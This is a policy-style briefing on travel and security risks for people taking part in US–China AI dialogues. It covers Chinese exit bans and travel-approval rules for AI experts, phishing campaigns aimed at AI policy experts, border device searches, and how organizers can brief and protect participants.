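China can stop both foreigners and its own citizens from leaving, but the two groups face different risks. Foreigners in the known cases usually had some connection to a criminal investigation, a business dispute or a relative in trouble. Chinese AI experts face a newer problem. The government reportedly wants some of them to get permission before any trip abroad, which could keep them from attending dialogues outside China.

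An exit ban is milder than detention. The person can usually stay in a hotel, use a phone and travel within the country, but can't get through passport control. A ban can still keep someone from their job and family for years. The US–China consular convention requires notice of detentions but not of exit bans, so a US consulate may not hear about a ban unless the traveler calls.

### The legal grounds for stopping a visitor

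The main rules for foreigners are in Article 28 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Suspects and defendants in criminal cases can't leave, nor can convicts who haven't finished their sentences. Courts can bar people involved in unresolved civil cases, and central departments and provincial governments can bar people who owe wages to their workers. A final catch-all covers "other circumstances" in Chinese laws and administrative regulations.

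For most dialogue participants, the catch-all matters more than the specific grounds. It covers exit bans under the Counter-Espionage Law and the Supervision Law of 2018. The Supervision Law lets anti-corruption investigators stop not only the person they are investigating but also people connected to the case from leaving China.

In civil cases, Chinese courts can bar a company's legal representative or responsible managers from leaving China over the company's debts, so an executive whose firm is fighting a Chinese supplier in court should talk to the firm's lawyers before flying. A professor with no business interests in China faces little risk of this kind.

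### Why people find out at the airport

A court, ministry or police force usually decides on an exit ban and sends the person's name to the immigration authorities, whose officers stop them at the border. Someone who doesn't know about the underlying case has no reason to ask about a ban, and may first learn of it at the airport after checking in.

Feng Chongyi, a China scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, was barred from leaving China at Guangzhou airport in March 2017, after a trip to research Chinese human rights lawyers. State security officers questioned him for about a week and then let him fly home. Feng was a permanent resident of Australia but had traveled on his Chinese passport, so Australian diplomats could do little for him.

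Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have had a clearer duty to tell people when they are banned from leaving. Article 6 of State Council Order No. 841, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), requires the authority that decides on a ban to give the person the facts, reasons and legal basis for it in writing, and to explain how to challenge it. But the authority need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Border officers then tell the traveler only what that authority has passed on to them.

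Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read Article 6 as requiring notice before a ban takes effect. Their reading may be optimistic, because the text sets no deadline for telling the person. The new duty to notify should help a businessman in a contract dispute, but it probably won't help a researcher whom state security suspects of spying, because the exception seems to fit that case exactly.

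### Two Americans in 2025

Chenyue Mao, a managing director at the American bank Wells Fargo, could not leave China after entering in the summer of 2025. She is a US citizen who was born in Shanghai and lives in Atlanta. The bank suspended all travel to China in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker’s Exit Blocked* (2025).

China's foreign ministry confirmed the ban and attributed it to a criminal case, saying Mao had to cooperate with the investigation, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Article 28 mentions suspects and defendants but not witnesses, so if Mao was only a witness, the authorities must have relied on the catch-all clause or applied the law beyond its wording.

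Mao got home that September, after negotiations between the two governments. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), US and Chinese officials had just struck a deal over TikTok in Madrid, but it was unclear whether they had discussed her there. China's foreign ministry repeated that the country handles such matters according to law.

The second American worked for the US Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, and had gone to China to visit family. Officers took his passport and devices in Chengdu on 14 April 2025, according to a summary of New York Times reporting by USAfrica (2025). They returned both by 22 April but still would not let him leave the country. The State Department confirmed the ban in July and stressed that he had traveled "in a personal capacity". There appears to be no public report of how his case ended.

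According to a Washington Post account in The Sun, he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application. Describing the trip as private did not protect him, which is a warning for serving officials who join Track 1.5 meetings in a personal capacity. The penalties for such omissions have grown. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) explains that false statements on a visa application used to lead mainly to a refusal. Under Article 5 of Order No. 841, they can now bring an entry ban of one to five years.

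Participants should also make sure their visa covers the visit. Border officers can turn away a foreigner who seems likely to do something the visa doesn't allow, and they don't have to give a reason. If someone enters as a tourist and then spends three days debating AI policy, the authorities can easily accuse them of breaking the terms of their visa.

### How a ban ends

How a person can get an exit ban lifted depends on why the authorities imposed it. In a civil case, the person may be able to settle, pay or offer security for the debt. In a criminal case, the ban should end when investigators drop the case or the person has served any sentence. If the authorities imposed the ban because they want a relative to return from abroad, the person may be unable to do anything to get it lifted.

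China barred Daniel Hsu, an American, from leaving for more than four years, although no Chinese court had convicted him of a crime. He believed the authorities were trying to make his father return to China. Martina of Reuters reported that China let him leave days before the US and Chinese leaders met in November 2021. The United States deported seven Chinese convicts at about the same time, but a US official denied that this was an exchange. Journal-News' *US government employee banned from leaving China* reports that two American siblings could not go home for three years.

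Diplomacy seems to have mattered more than any legal argument in both Hsu's case and Mao's. That is a reason to tell the embassy about a ban immediately, so that diplomats can raise the case. It also suggests that a ban may be harder to get lifted if it doesn't coincide with a summit.

### The US travel advisory

The 4 September advisory in the US State Department's *China* (2026) puts mainland China at Level 2, the second lowest of four levels, partly because of "the use of exit bans without a fair and transparent process under the law". The department says Americans may learn of a ban only "when they attempt to depart China", and that there "may be no available legal process" to contest it in court.

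According to the department, China has used exit bans to make people take part in investigations, to settle civil disputes in favor of Chinese citizens, to bring people back from abroad and to gain leverage over foreign governments. It also reports that officials have told some Americans they could leave only if they gave certain testimony, even when the Americans said it would be false.

The State Department's list of people whom Chinese authorities may target fits a typical American delegation fairly well. It includes Americans of Chinese heritage, people who have worked for the US military or intelligence agencies, anyone with "current or former connections to the U.S. government", and anyone on a trip funded by the US government. An organizer with a State Department grant should tell participants about the funding before they accept. But the advisory gives no numbers, and belonging to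 a listed group does not mean that a person is likely to face an exit ban.

A US passport doesn't always protect Chinese-born Americans from exit bans. The department says China has imposed bans on some people who entered on US passports, while denying that they were American. Former Chinese citizens who never formally gave up their status may also have to cancel their household registration before they can leave, which is much easier to sort out before the trip than during the workshop week.

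### How many foreigners are under exit bans?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many foreigners are under exit bans. Hansler's CNN article, *China allows American banker placed under exit ban to leave country*, says China had stopped "scores of Americans" from leaving but doesn't explain the figure. NextShark's *Wells Fargo banker released from China exit ban after diplomatic push* cites advocacy groups' estimate that dozens of Americans were still stuck after Mao's release. Both figures are rough, and advocacy groups will mostly know about families who asked them for help.

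Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, two business law scholars in California, identified 128 cases of foreigners under exit bans between 1995 and 2019, including 29 Americans and 44 Canadians. Their count is useful because it consists of individual cases, but it misses any that families and companies kept quiet, so the true number is higher. In 2023, Reuters searched the database of China's Supreme People's Court and found that cases mentioning exit bans had increased eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Most were civil cases, and the search covered Chinese citizens as well as foreigners. Courts don't publish every case, so some of the increase may reflect changes in what they published.

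Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, found little scholarship on the country's exit controls. An American or European AI researcher with no business or family dispute in China seems unlikely to face an exit ban during a short visit. There is no public case of China stopping a foreigner from leaving because of a US–China AI dialogue.

### Chinese experts need permission to travel

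China has long controlled travel abroad by people with sensitive knowledge. Nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies are used to asking permission, and state companies often keep their senior executives' passports. Until recently, engineers at private technology companies could travel much more freely, though some had to report their trips.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them outright from going. It said officials worried that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. Beijing sees Canada's arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in much the same way. Chinese officials' fear that their experts will be detained closely resembles American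 fears about visiting China.

Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao founded Manus, a maker of AI agents, in Beijing and moved it to Singapore in 2025. That December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the two founders, who were living in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

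The restrictions then spread to people who were not involved in a foreign deal. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May that government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for overseas trips. The agencies chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. It was unclear how many people this covered. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

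By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. The controls may not have affected every restricted expert's family, and people could still travel with permission. Bloomberg's sources expected the government to add more names.

Beijing has not publicly confirmed the 2025 advice, the ban on the Manus founders, the approval requirement or its extension to families. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. The country's planning agency did announce in April its decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

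The travel reports rely largely on anonymous sources, who may know their own company's rules better than national policy. But three news organizations reported parts of the same trend over about 19 months, and the trend fits what the government has published about keeping technology in China. Organizers should assume that the approval requirement exists, but not that it covers every Chinese AI researcher.

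### What Order No. 841 changes

The text of Order No. 841 is public. Xinhua's short announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), devotes much of its space to safety warnings for Chinese tourists. Its only reference to the new bans is that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

Article 4 contains those measures for Chinese citizens. Someone who breaks the law abroad in a way that endangers "national security and interests" can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after returning. A central government department can impose this ban, and so can the government of the person's home province once an embassy or another body has verified the facts. Someone who violates China's rules on exporting technology can also be barred from leaving if the violation "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The Commerce Ministry or another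 central department decides, and Zhou points out that this ban has no fixed time limit.

Article 4 doesn't require a conviction for either kind of ban. Suppose a Chinese engineer at a meeting in Singapore describes a technique that turns out to be on China's list of restricted exports. Officials wouldn't have to prosecute him to stop him from leaving China again. He might return without trouble and discover the ban a year later, when he tries to leave for another conference.

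Before the order, Article 12 of the 2012 law already allowed central departments to impose exit bans on any citizen who might endanger national security or interests. The order makes the link to technology explicit, which should make it easier for the Commerce Ministry to act. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), saw the rules as another sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of important technology and know-how.

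Under Article 3, any person or organization that writes an invitation letter is responsible for its truth and must help the authorities check it. The 2012 law already made hosts in China responsible for letters that foreigners use to get visas. The new wording covers travel both into and out of China and isn't limited to inviters in China, so on its face it also applies to an American think tank that invites a professor from Shanghai. China would struggle to punish a think tank in Washington, but it can stop the professor at the border if he relied on a false letter. An organizer should therefore describe the meeting accurately. Calling a policy dialogue with former Pentagon officials an "academic conference on machine learning" might help the guest get approval, but he would have to explain the difference later.

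Article 5 requires immigration officers to refuse visas or entry to foreigners whom China has barred under its countermeasures list, its malicious entity list or its unreliable entity list (a Commerce Ministry list used mostly against foreign companies). Not every listing includes an entry ban, so a participant whose organization is on one of these lists should check the terms before booking a flight.

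A week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, said that people with lawful reasons for going abroad need not worry, because the rules are aimed at those who break the law across borders, ABC News reported. This is probably true for tourists and students, but it is less reassuring for AI researchers because officials decide which activities are illegal and "may endanger" is a low standard.

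Song and Guan say the order creates no general system of exit approval and that the authorities may not stop someone solely because of their job or employer. But they name AI researchers among the people who need particular care, and advise key technical staff to check before a trip whether what they plan to discuss is controlled, and to keep a record of the check.

If they are right about the law, Order No. 841 can't be the whole basis for the approvals that Bloomberg described, since those depend on a person's importance and not on any violation. Perhaps officials rely on the broader national security power in the 2012 law, or just pressure employers. The difference matters at the airport because an employer's refusal is an internal matter, as Song and Guan explain in discussing public officials, and border officers enforce only bans imposed by a competent authority. An employer's approval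 also doesn't guarantee that border officers will let the person through.

### Accepting an invitation abroad

A Chinese researcher should first find out whether she needs approval, and from whom. A law professor who writes about AI will probably go through her university's usual procedure. A senior engineer at DeepSeek may also need a government agency's permission, and her company may be holding her passport. Either of them should ask her employer before accepting an invitation, because dropping out after being announced as a speaker attracts questions that declining privately would not.

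Her application and invitation letter should match each other and what she will actually do. If the program changes after she gets approval, for example if the organizer adds a closed session with serving US officials, she needs to know in time to seek approval again. She should also agree with her employer on which technical subjects she may discuss. A written record could help her if someone later accuses her of exporting technology, though it wouldn't bind the authorities.

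Moving the meeting to a neutral country helps less than it used to. The 2025 advice concerned trips to the United States, so a researcher could follow it and still go to Singapore, but the approval requirement Bloomberg described applies to overseas travel in general. If the meeting is in Beijing, researchers in China don't have to leave the country, but every foreign guest comes under Chinese exit rules.

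The engineers who know most about China's leading models are therefore the most likely to miss meetings abroad. Policy scholars and retired officials may still be able to attend, and they can discuss treaties and incident hotlines, but they will be less able to explain how a Chinese lab tests its models. An organizer who wants to discuss testing may have to hold that discussion in China or limit it to published work that other participants can present.

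If a guest withdraws at short notice, the organizer shouldn't press her for the reason. She may not know it, and if she does, emailing it to a foreigner could make her position worse.

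## How should participants handle phones, laptops and messages?

Participants should travel with few files, check unexpected invitations before answering them, and agree in advance on how to message each other and who may take notes.

Hackers may send participants fake invitations weeks before a meeting. During the trip, border officers may search a phone, or someone may copy a laptop left in a hotel room. Intelligence services can intercept calls and messages. Months later, an investigator may read notes that attribute a careless remark to a Chinese professor who thought she was speaking in confidence. Fake invitations are the best documented of these risks, and they also reach people who don't travel.

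### Fake invitations and requests for advice

In May 2024, hackers emailed a harmful attachment to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organization, according to the cybersecurity company Proofpoint. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the hackers wrote to its employees at work and personal addresses, pretending to be ChatGPT users who needed help. The attachment contained SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. Personal accounts usually have weaker protection, which may be why the hackers tried both.

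The evidence that these hackers were Chinese is limited. Cisco Talos, a team of security researchers, had found signs that SugarGh0st's users spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint added no further evidence. OpenAI described the hackers only as "suspected China-based". Cisco Talos also found that SugarGh0st's users had disguised the program with conference invitations and a conference registration form.

A different group targeted China specialists in July and August 2025. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes emails to people at US government bodies, think tanks and universities, most of whom worked on trade, economic policy or relations with China. In some emails, the group posed as the US-China Business Council and invited recipients to a closed-door briefing. In others, it posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and asked for comments on a draft sanctions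 bill. Proofpoint does not say how many people were targeted. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that business groups, law firms and at least one foreign government also received fake emails.

Proofpoint attributed this campaign with high confidence to a group often called APT41, which works as a private contractor in Chengdu. US prosecutors indicted members of the group in 2020 and said they had claimed links to the MSS. The evidence of who sent the emails is therefore good, but the evidence of who ordered them is weaker. In a letter about the campaign, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) worried that people would now doubt the committee's genuine emails. Dialogue organizers have the same problem, since they also write to strangers about closed meetings.

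*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes the case closest to this field. Hackers used the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist, to invite AI policy experts to join an advisory committee or contribute to a report on export controls. The hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page only after an expert replied. Experts who signed in there could lose their accounts even if they used two-step verification, because the hackers captured the whole session. In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst about the military's use of Claude.

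This campaign targeted fewer than ten people, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who found the message slightly odd, asked others in the field, and realized he was dealing with an impostor. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group "China-aligned", but the company did not tie the group directly to the Chinese government, and Beijing has long denied hacking of this kind.

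No one has publicly reported a successful break-in from these three campaigns, but a similar operation in Asia did succeed. Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that Cisco found about 350 compromised devices in eight countries. Cisco discovered the operation in March 2026, when the hackers were targeting academics and think tanks in Taiwan with bait that included fake invitations to real events. Requests from reporters also need checking. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonates real people to get into email accounts, and ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that an impostor had used the name of a reporter it works with.

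Engler's check is the best-supported precaution because it exposed a real attack on someone in AI policy. A participant should call the supposed sender on a number she already has, since a reply to the email would go to the hacker. Security keys and passkeys are nearly as well supported. They work only on the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page gets nothing useful from them. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in 2017. Keys don't protect against harmful attachments, so it is safer to have the employer's security team check an unexpected file before opening it.

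### Searches at the US border

US border officers can search a phone or laptop by hand, without a warrant or any suspicion of its owner, when a traveler enters or leaves the country. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), the directive in force since January, calls this a basic search. An advanced search, in which officers connect equipment to copy or analyze the contents, requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a "national security concern". An officer could easily decide that a traveler who works on AI in Beijing raises such a concern.

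The directive tells officers to disconnect the device from the internet and not to open files that exist only online. Officers can still read emails and messages stored on the phone, where apps usually keep copies. They can ask for the password and can hold a device they cannot open, normally for up to five days. NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, says some people have waited weeks or months. It adds that the agency can share what it finds with others, which then follow their own rules.

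Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made a record 55,318 device searches in fiscal year 2025, up from 47,047 the year before (Oliver 2026, *U.S. border agents searching electronic devices is way up*). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* reports that searches rose 32 percent in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 compared with a year earlier, to 47,517 basic and 4,564 advanced searches.

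CBP searched the devices of roughly one in 7,600 travelers in fiscal 2025, based on the total of about 419 million travelers given in the law firm Steptoe's guide *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*. But officers don't choose people only at random. CP24's *Electronic device searches by US border officials are on the rise* (2025) reports that about 78 percent of those searched in fiscal 2024 were not US citizens. A Chinese AI researcher's chance of a search is presumably well above average, though CBP doesn't appear to publish figures by nationality or profession.

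Refusing a device search is much riskier for visitors than for Americans. A visa holder or tourist who refuses may be turned away, lose the visa or face deportation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Learning How to Navigate Digital Device Searches at the US Border*. Officers can't deny a US citizen entry for refusing, but they can keep the device. Green-card holders have similar protection, although press-freedom groups warn that a refusal may lead officers to question their status. A Chinese guest should therefore decide before the flight whether she would unlock her phone, and leave it at home if she wouldn't.

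The courts are unlikely to protect travelers from phone searches soon. In September 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled that border officers need no warrant or suspicion to search a phone by hand. Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, objects that the ruling ended protections lower courts had begun to build. He argues that a rule made for cargo and suitcases makes little sense for phones, which rarely carry contraband but hold a great deal of private information. One traveler, George Anibowei, has asked the Supreme Court to require a warrant. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the appeals courts as "intractably divided" over the rules.

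### Searches in China

The MSS has had detailed rules for inspecting devices since 1 July 2024, and they don't require a judge's approval. Officers need approval from a superior at the municipal level or above, according to Chinascope's *Warrantless Phone Searches Allowed Under New Chinese National Security Regulations*. Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* lists text messages, emails, group chats, documents and app logs among the data they can collect.

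Chinascope, a website that summarizes Chinese news, also reported that customs officers in Shenzhen and Shanghai had begun checking arriving travelers' phones and laptops at random. The MSS has denied that the rules let it search ordinary travelers, and says the rules apply to people and organizations connected with counterespionage work. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because customs is a separate service with its own powers. China publishes no count of device searches, so nobody can say whether a visitor's devices are more likely to be searched in Shanghai or in San Francisco. After the rules came out, some Japanese companies told staff to leave their usual smartphones at home.

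Chinese police who search a phone can extract its contents by installing an app called Massistant, according to an analysis published in July 2025 by the American security company Lookout. The app can collect photos, contacts, location records and text messages, as well as messages from apps such as Signal. Officers need to have the phone in their hands and unlocked. Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but doesn't help once the police have opened one of them. Lookout's analysis doesn't establish how often police use the app on foreign visitors' phones.

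Refusing to unlock a phone is also risky in China, because the Counter-Espionage Law requires people to cooperate with an investigation. Hong Kong police have had the power to demand passwords in national security cases since March 2026, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong amends security law to allow police to demand phone passwords* (2026). Organizers who see Hong Kong as a halfway point between the two systems should take this into account.

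The evidence about hotel rooms is older and weaker. In 2008 the Associated Press reported that US investigators were looking into whether Chinese officials had secretly copied a government laptop during a visit to Beijing by then Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez. China denied it, and the investigators don't appear to have published a finding. Official travel advice still treats such copying as routine. A security service with access to the hotel could easily do it, and the owner would probably never know.

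### What to take and what to leave behind

A clean device is a phone or laptop prepared for one trip and holding only what the traveler needs for it, so little is lost if an officer copies it or a thief takes it. China specialists have worked this way for years. In 2012 the *New York Times* described how Kenneth Lieberthal, a Brookings scholar and former White House official, left his own phone and laptop at home when he went to China. He took borrowed ones, wiped them before and after the trip, and kept the phone with him at all times.

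Taking clean devices is customary, but no known study compares travelers who took them with travelers who didn't. The reasoning is still sound, because nobody can copy a file that isn't on the device. Other habits have less support. For instance, some travelers put their phones in a metal box during meetings, which may stop a hacked phone from transmitting but won't necessarily stop it from recording.

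The device should have its own email account, because connecting it to the participant's work account could give anyone who compromises it access to years of email. She should protect the new account with a security key or passkey, like any other account. She can forward the few messages she needs to it and close it afterwards.

Turning a device off completely before the border makes it much harder for forensic equipment to extract data, because the storage stays encrypted until someone enters the password. Sleep mode or a locked screen doesn't have the same effect. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends a full shutdown, a long password and the latest software updates. The engineering behind this advice is well understood, but it only helps against a search without the password, so it doesn't protect a visitor who unlocks her device to avoid missing the workshop.

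An American normally needs no license to take an ordinary laptop to China, but she may need one for the files on it. Controlled technical information leaves the United States when the laptop does, even if she never opens the files. License exceptions for work tools and personal baggage cover some controlled items, as long as the traveler keeps them under her "effective control" and brings them home. Under the export regulations, a hotel safe counts as effective control, although it wouldn't stop a state security service. Encrypting the files doesn't solve the problem either, because the regulations' exclusion for some strongly encrypted transfers doesn't apply when someone deliberately stores the data in China. CBP's directive lists export-controlled information among the things that searches uncover, and officers can search for it when travelers leave the United States. It is simplest to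 take no unpublished technical files.

Chinese participants have a similar reason to leave their work laptops behind. China's State Secrets Law forbids taking secret material out of the country without approval, and a professor who advises a ministry may have forgotten a sensitive draft in an old email.

### VPNs, encryption and messages

Chinese networks block Gmail, Google Docs, Signal and WhatsApp. Many visitors get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server abroad. China permits only state-approved international connections, and police have fined residents for using others. There is no well-known case of a short-term visitor going to prison just for reading email through a VPN, but using an unapproved one gives the police an easy violation to cite if they are already interested in someone. A foreign SIM card with roaming usually avoids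 the blocks without a VPN, because the phone company routes the data through the visitor's home country. Some multinational companies also have approved connections for their staff.

Ordinary encryption is less of a problem than some travel guides suggest. China once required foreigners to get permission for many encryption products, but its Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, exempts mass-market consumer products from import licensing. A standard phone or a laptop with the usual disk encryption shouldn't need a permit.

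The two sides should agree on a messaging channel before the trip. WeChat is the obvious choice for Chinese participants, but its operator can read the messages and has to help the Chinese authorities. In 2020, researchers at the University of Toronto found that WeChat also scanned files that users outside China sent each other, and used them to improve its censorship in China. US intelligence agencies have also collected foreigners' messages from American providers without a warrant for each person. After Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks in 2024, US officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps, because phone companies can't read messages sent through them.

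Signal is a good choice for two Americans, but using it can harm a colleague in Beijing. She would probably need an unapproved VPN and a foreign app-store account, and a police officer who found the app might ask whom she was hiding her messages from. Intelligence recruiters also like to move conversations to encrypted apps, so a sudden request to switch looks suspicious in both countries. WeChat or ordinary email is usually better for flights, rooms and the agenda, with sensitive discussion kept for the meeting itself. If participants want a more private channel, the Chinese participants should choose it because they know what their employers allow.

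### Notes, recordings and AI tools

A participant's notes can harm the people she met. If they record that a named professor criticized a ministry's draft, the professor is relying on an American he met once to protect her files. Notes should therefore record ideas without names, and never link a remark to a recognizable job. A participant with reporting duties at home can keep the list of people she met separate from the account of what they said.

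AI note-takers create a fuller record than a human would, because they can identify speakers and keep every word. They can also send the transcript to everyone on a calendar invitation. In 2022 Phelim Kine, a *Politico* reporter who covers China, described using the transcription service Otter for an interview with a Uyghur activist. The next day, the company sent him an email that named the activist and asked about the purpose of the recording. The email was apparently an automatic customer survey, but it showed that the company's system held the sensitive part of the interview, the activist's identity. Secretly recording a conversation is also a crime in Massachusetts, so a participant who turns on a note-taker at a Boston workshop without telling anyone could be prosecuted.

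Translation apps and chatbots can also expose what participants type into them. In 2017 Norway's public broadcaster found that text people had pasted into the website Translate.com, including staff dismissals and passwords from the oil company Statoil, had become searchable on Google. The provider may also read what users type. OpenAI examined the SweetSpecter hackers' conversations with ChatGPT and found that they had asked which names would keep email attachments from being blocked. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order lasted several months. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. A participant who wants help with her notes can use a translation or transcription program that runs entirely on her own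 computer.

Shared documents record who wrote each sentence and when, so the edit history of joint recommendations may show which Chinese delegate proposed a line that Beijing disliked. Participants can instead give their comments aloud to one person, who types up the text and circulates a fresh copy without the history. This also means fewer emails with links to shared files, the kind the hackers imitated in July 2026.

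### After the trip, and the problem of looking secretive

A returning participant should not connect the travel laptop to her employer's network. She should use a different computer to change the passwords she used on the trip. Before handing the laptop to a security team or erasing it, she should copy whatever she needs for reports to an employer or a security office. If officials took the laptop out of her sight, as happened to the patent-office employee in Chengdu, she should tell the security team before anyone erases anything, because the team may want to look for an app like Massistant.

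Disappearing messages are lawful and sensible if the group agrees on them in advance and participants have no duty to keep the records. But deleting messages after learning of an investigation can be a crime in the United States. Messages set to disappear can also remain on a device, as they did on the phone that Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, used to contact Chinese intelligence.

Too much secrecy can itself cause suspicion, as Chengxuan Han's deleted phone data did in Detroit. CBP says it uses device searches to check what travelers say about the purpose of their trip, so an empty phone could make an honest answer harder to believe. A clean device should contain the invitation, the program, the hotel booking and some published papers. If an officer asks why it contains so little else, the participant should truthfully say that she uses this phone for travel. It helps if her employer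 lends such phones to everyone who goes abroad, because she can then show the officer a written policy.

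## How can organizers brief and protect participants?

Organizers can remove some risks before anyone travels and prepare for others, but they can't stop a government from detaining a guest. Most of the useful work comes early, while they can still change the venue, agenda, funding or guest list.

No organizer of a US–China AI dialogue appears to have published its own safety briefing or emergency plan. The closest published work is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers that identifies harm such meetings might do and suggests ways to avoid it. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which hosts a series of meetings between leading scientists, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers what people can discuss without leaking sensitive information. It does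 not cover whether attending makes participants more vulnerable to espionage, and explicitly leaves that question for others to study. Some organizers may have good private procedures, but newcomers have to adapt advice that universities and governments wrote for other kinds of trip.

### Two detentions that organizers should know about

Min Zin, an American citizen from Myanmar who runs the think tank ISP-Myanmar, flew to Kunming, China, on 3 June 2026 for an academic workshop. Officers detained him when he landed, according to NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026). NPR's sources say a Chinese academic institution had invited him, while the State Department says the Chinese government did. China accuses him of espionage. AsiaOne's *Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans* (2026) reported that he was still in custody in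 late November.

A Chinese invitation did not protect Min Zin from arrest, nor did a record of several trips to China without trouble, which Kurlantzick describes in *China's Transnational Repression Is Being Met With a Deafening Silence*. Kurlantzick thinks Min Zin was almost certainly arrested for his activism and his institute's research on Chinese investment in Myanmar. That is plausible, though China has published no evidence either way. Kurlantzick also calls such cases "now the norm", but Scholars at Risk (2026), a network that monitors attacks on academics, calls detentions of US citizens in China rare, which fits the small number of known cases better.

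The second American is Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born seismologist who specializes in detecting North Korean nuclear tests. China has held him since November 2024 and charged him with espionage the following May. AsiaOne reports that the US government funded his work, but that the work is publicly available and was never classified. His wife says interrogators have questioned him about it more than 100 times. A speaker can therefore interest Chinese investigators even if an American export lawyer has approved the slides.

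Neither man worked on AI, so an organizer who asked guests only about their AI research would have missed what probably put these two in danger.

### Before the invitations go out

Organizers should trace the dialogue's funding to its original source and tell participants what they find. US government funding can put an American traveler at greater risk in China, and a Chinese professor needs to know who is paying because her employer will ask.

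The choice of host matters for the same reason. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call for more scientists and industry experts in unofficial dialogues and propose that US national laboratories help run them. Both work at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Its staff would bring technical skill, but a Chinese engineer would find an invitation from Sandia much harder to explain at home than one from a university.

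Once the organizer has screened names against the sanctions and export lists, it can draft an agenda. Guest and Williams looked for topics that are unlikely to spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are. They suggest discussing national regulation, "red lines" that developers shouldn't cross, how accidents could happen, and lessons from testing models before release. They are more wary of techniques that make a model both safer and more useful, such as training it on human feedback. They also point out that people can reveal capabilities by accident, for instance by discussing which research their companies are investing in.

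This is a good first draft of an agenda, but Guest and Williams were thinking about harm to states, and some of their topics are riskier for the speaker. In a session on "Lessons from regulation", for example, a Chinese adviser could put herself at risk by citing a draft that her ministry hasn't published. The organizer can limit that session to rules already in force.

Lawyers should then review the slides, the speaking notes and any planned demonstration. An American lawyer can't clear a Chinese speaker's talk under Chinese law, so the Chinese co-host needs to arrange a separate review. If a speaker can lawfully publish the material first, that resolves most of the legal problem on the American side.

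The invitation letter should name every host and funder, say whether serving officials will attend, and describe the meeting the same way in English and Chinese. Under Order No. 841, the inviter is responsible for the letter's accuracy. The letter should also mention any closed session. The NSF SECURE Center's *Travel Resource Guide* (2026), which American universities use to brief traveling researchers, lists an invitation to a closed-door meeting, or one without phones, as a warning sign to report. Many Track II dialogues fit that description, so a professor will have much less to explain if the university's research-security office has already seen the agenda.

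### Asking each person in private

The organizer should speak to each participant privately rather than on a group call, at least two months ahead, about security clearances, employer rules, present and former citizenships, relatives in China and past government work. Given what happened to Min Zin, the organizer should also ask what else the participant and their institution publish. Participants don't have to answer; the organizer can explain why each point matters and let them work out how it applies to them.

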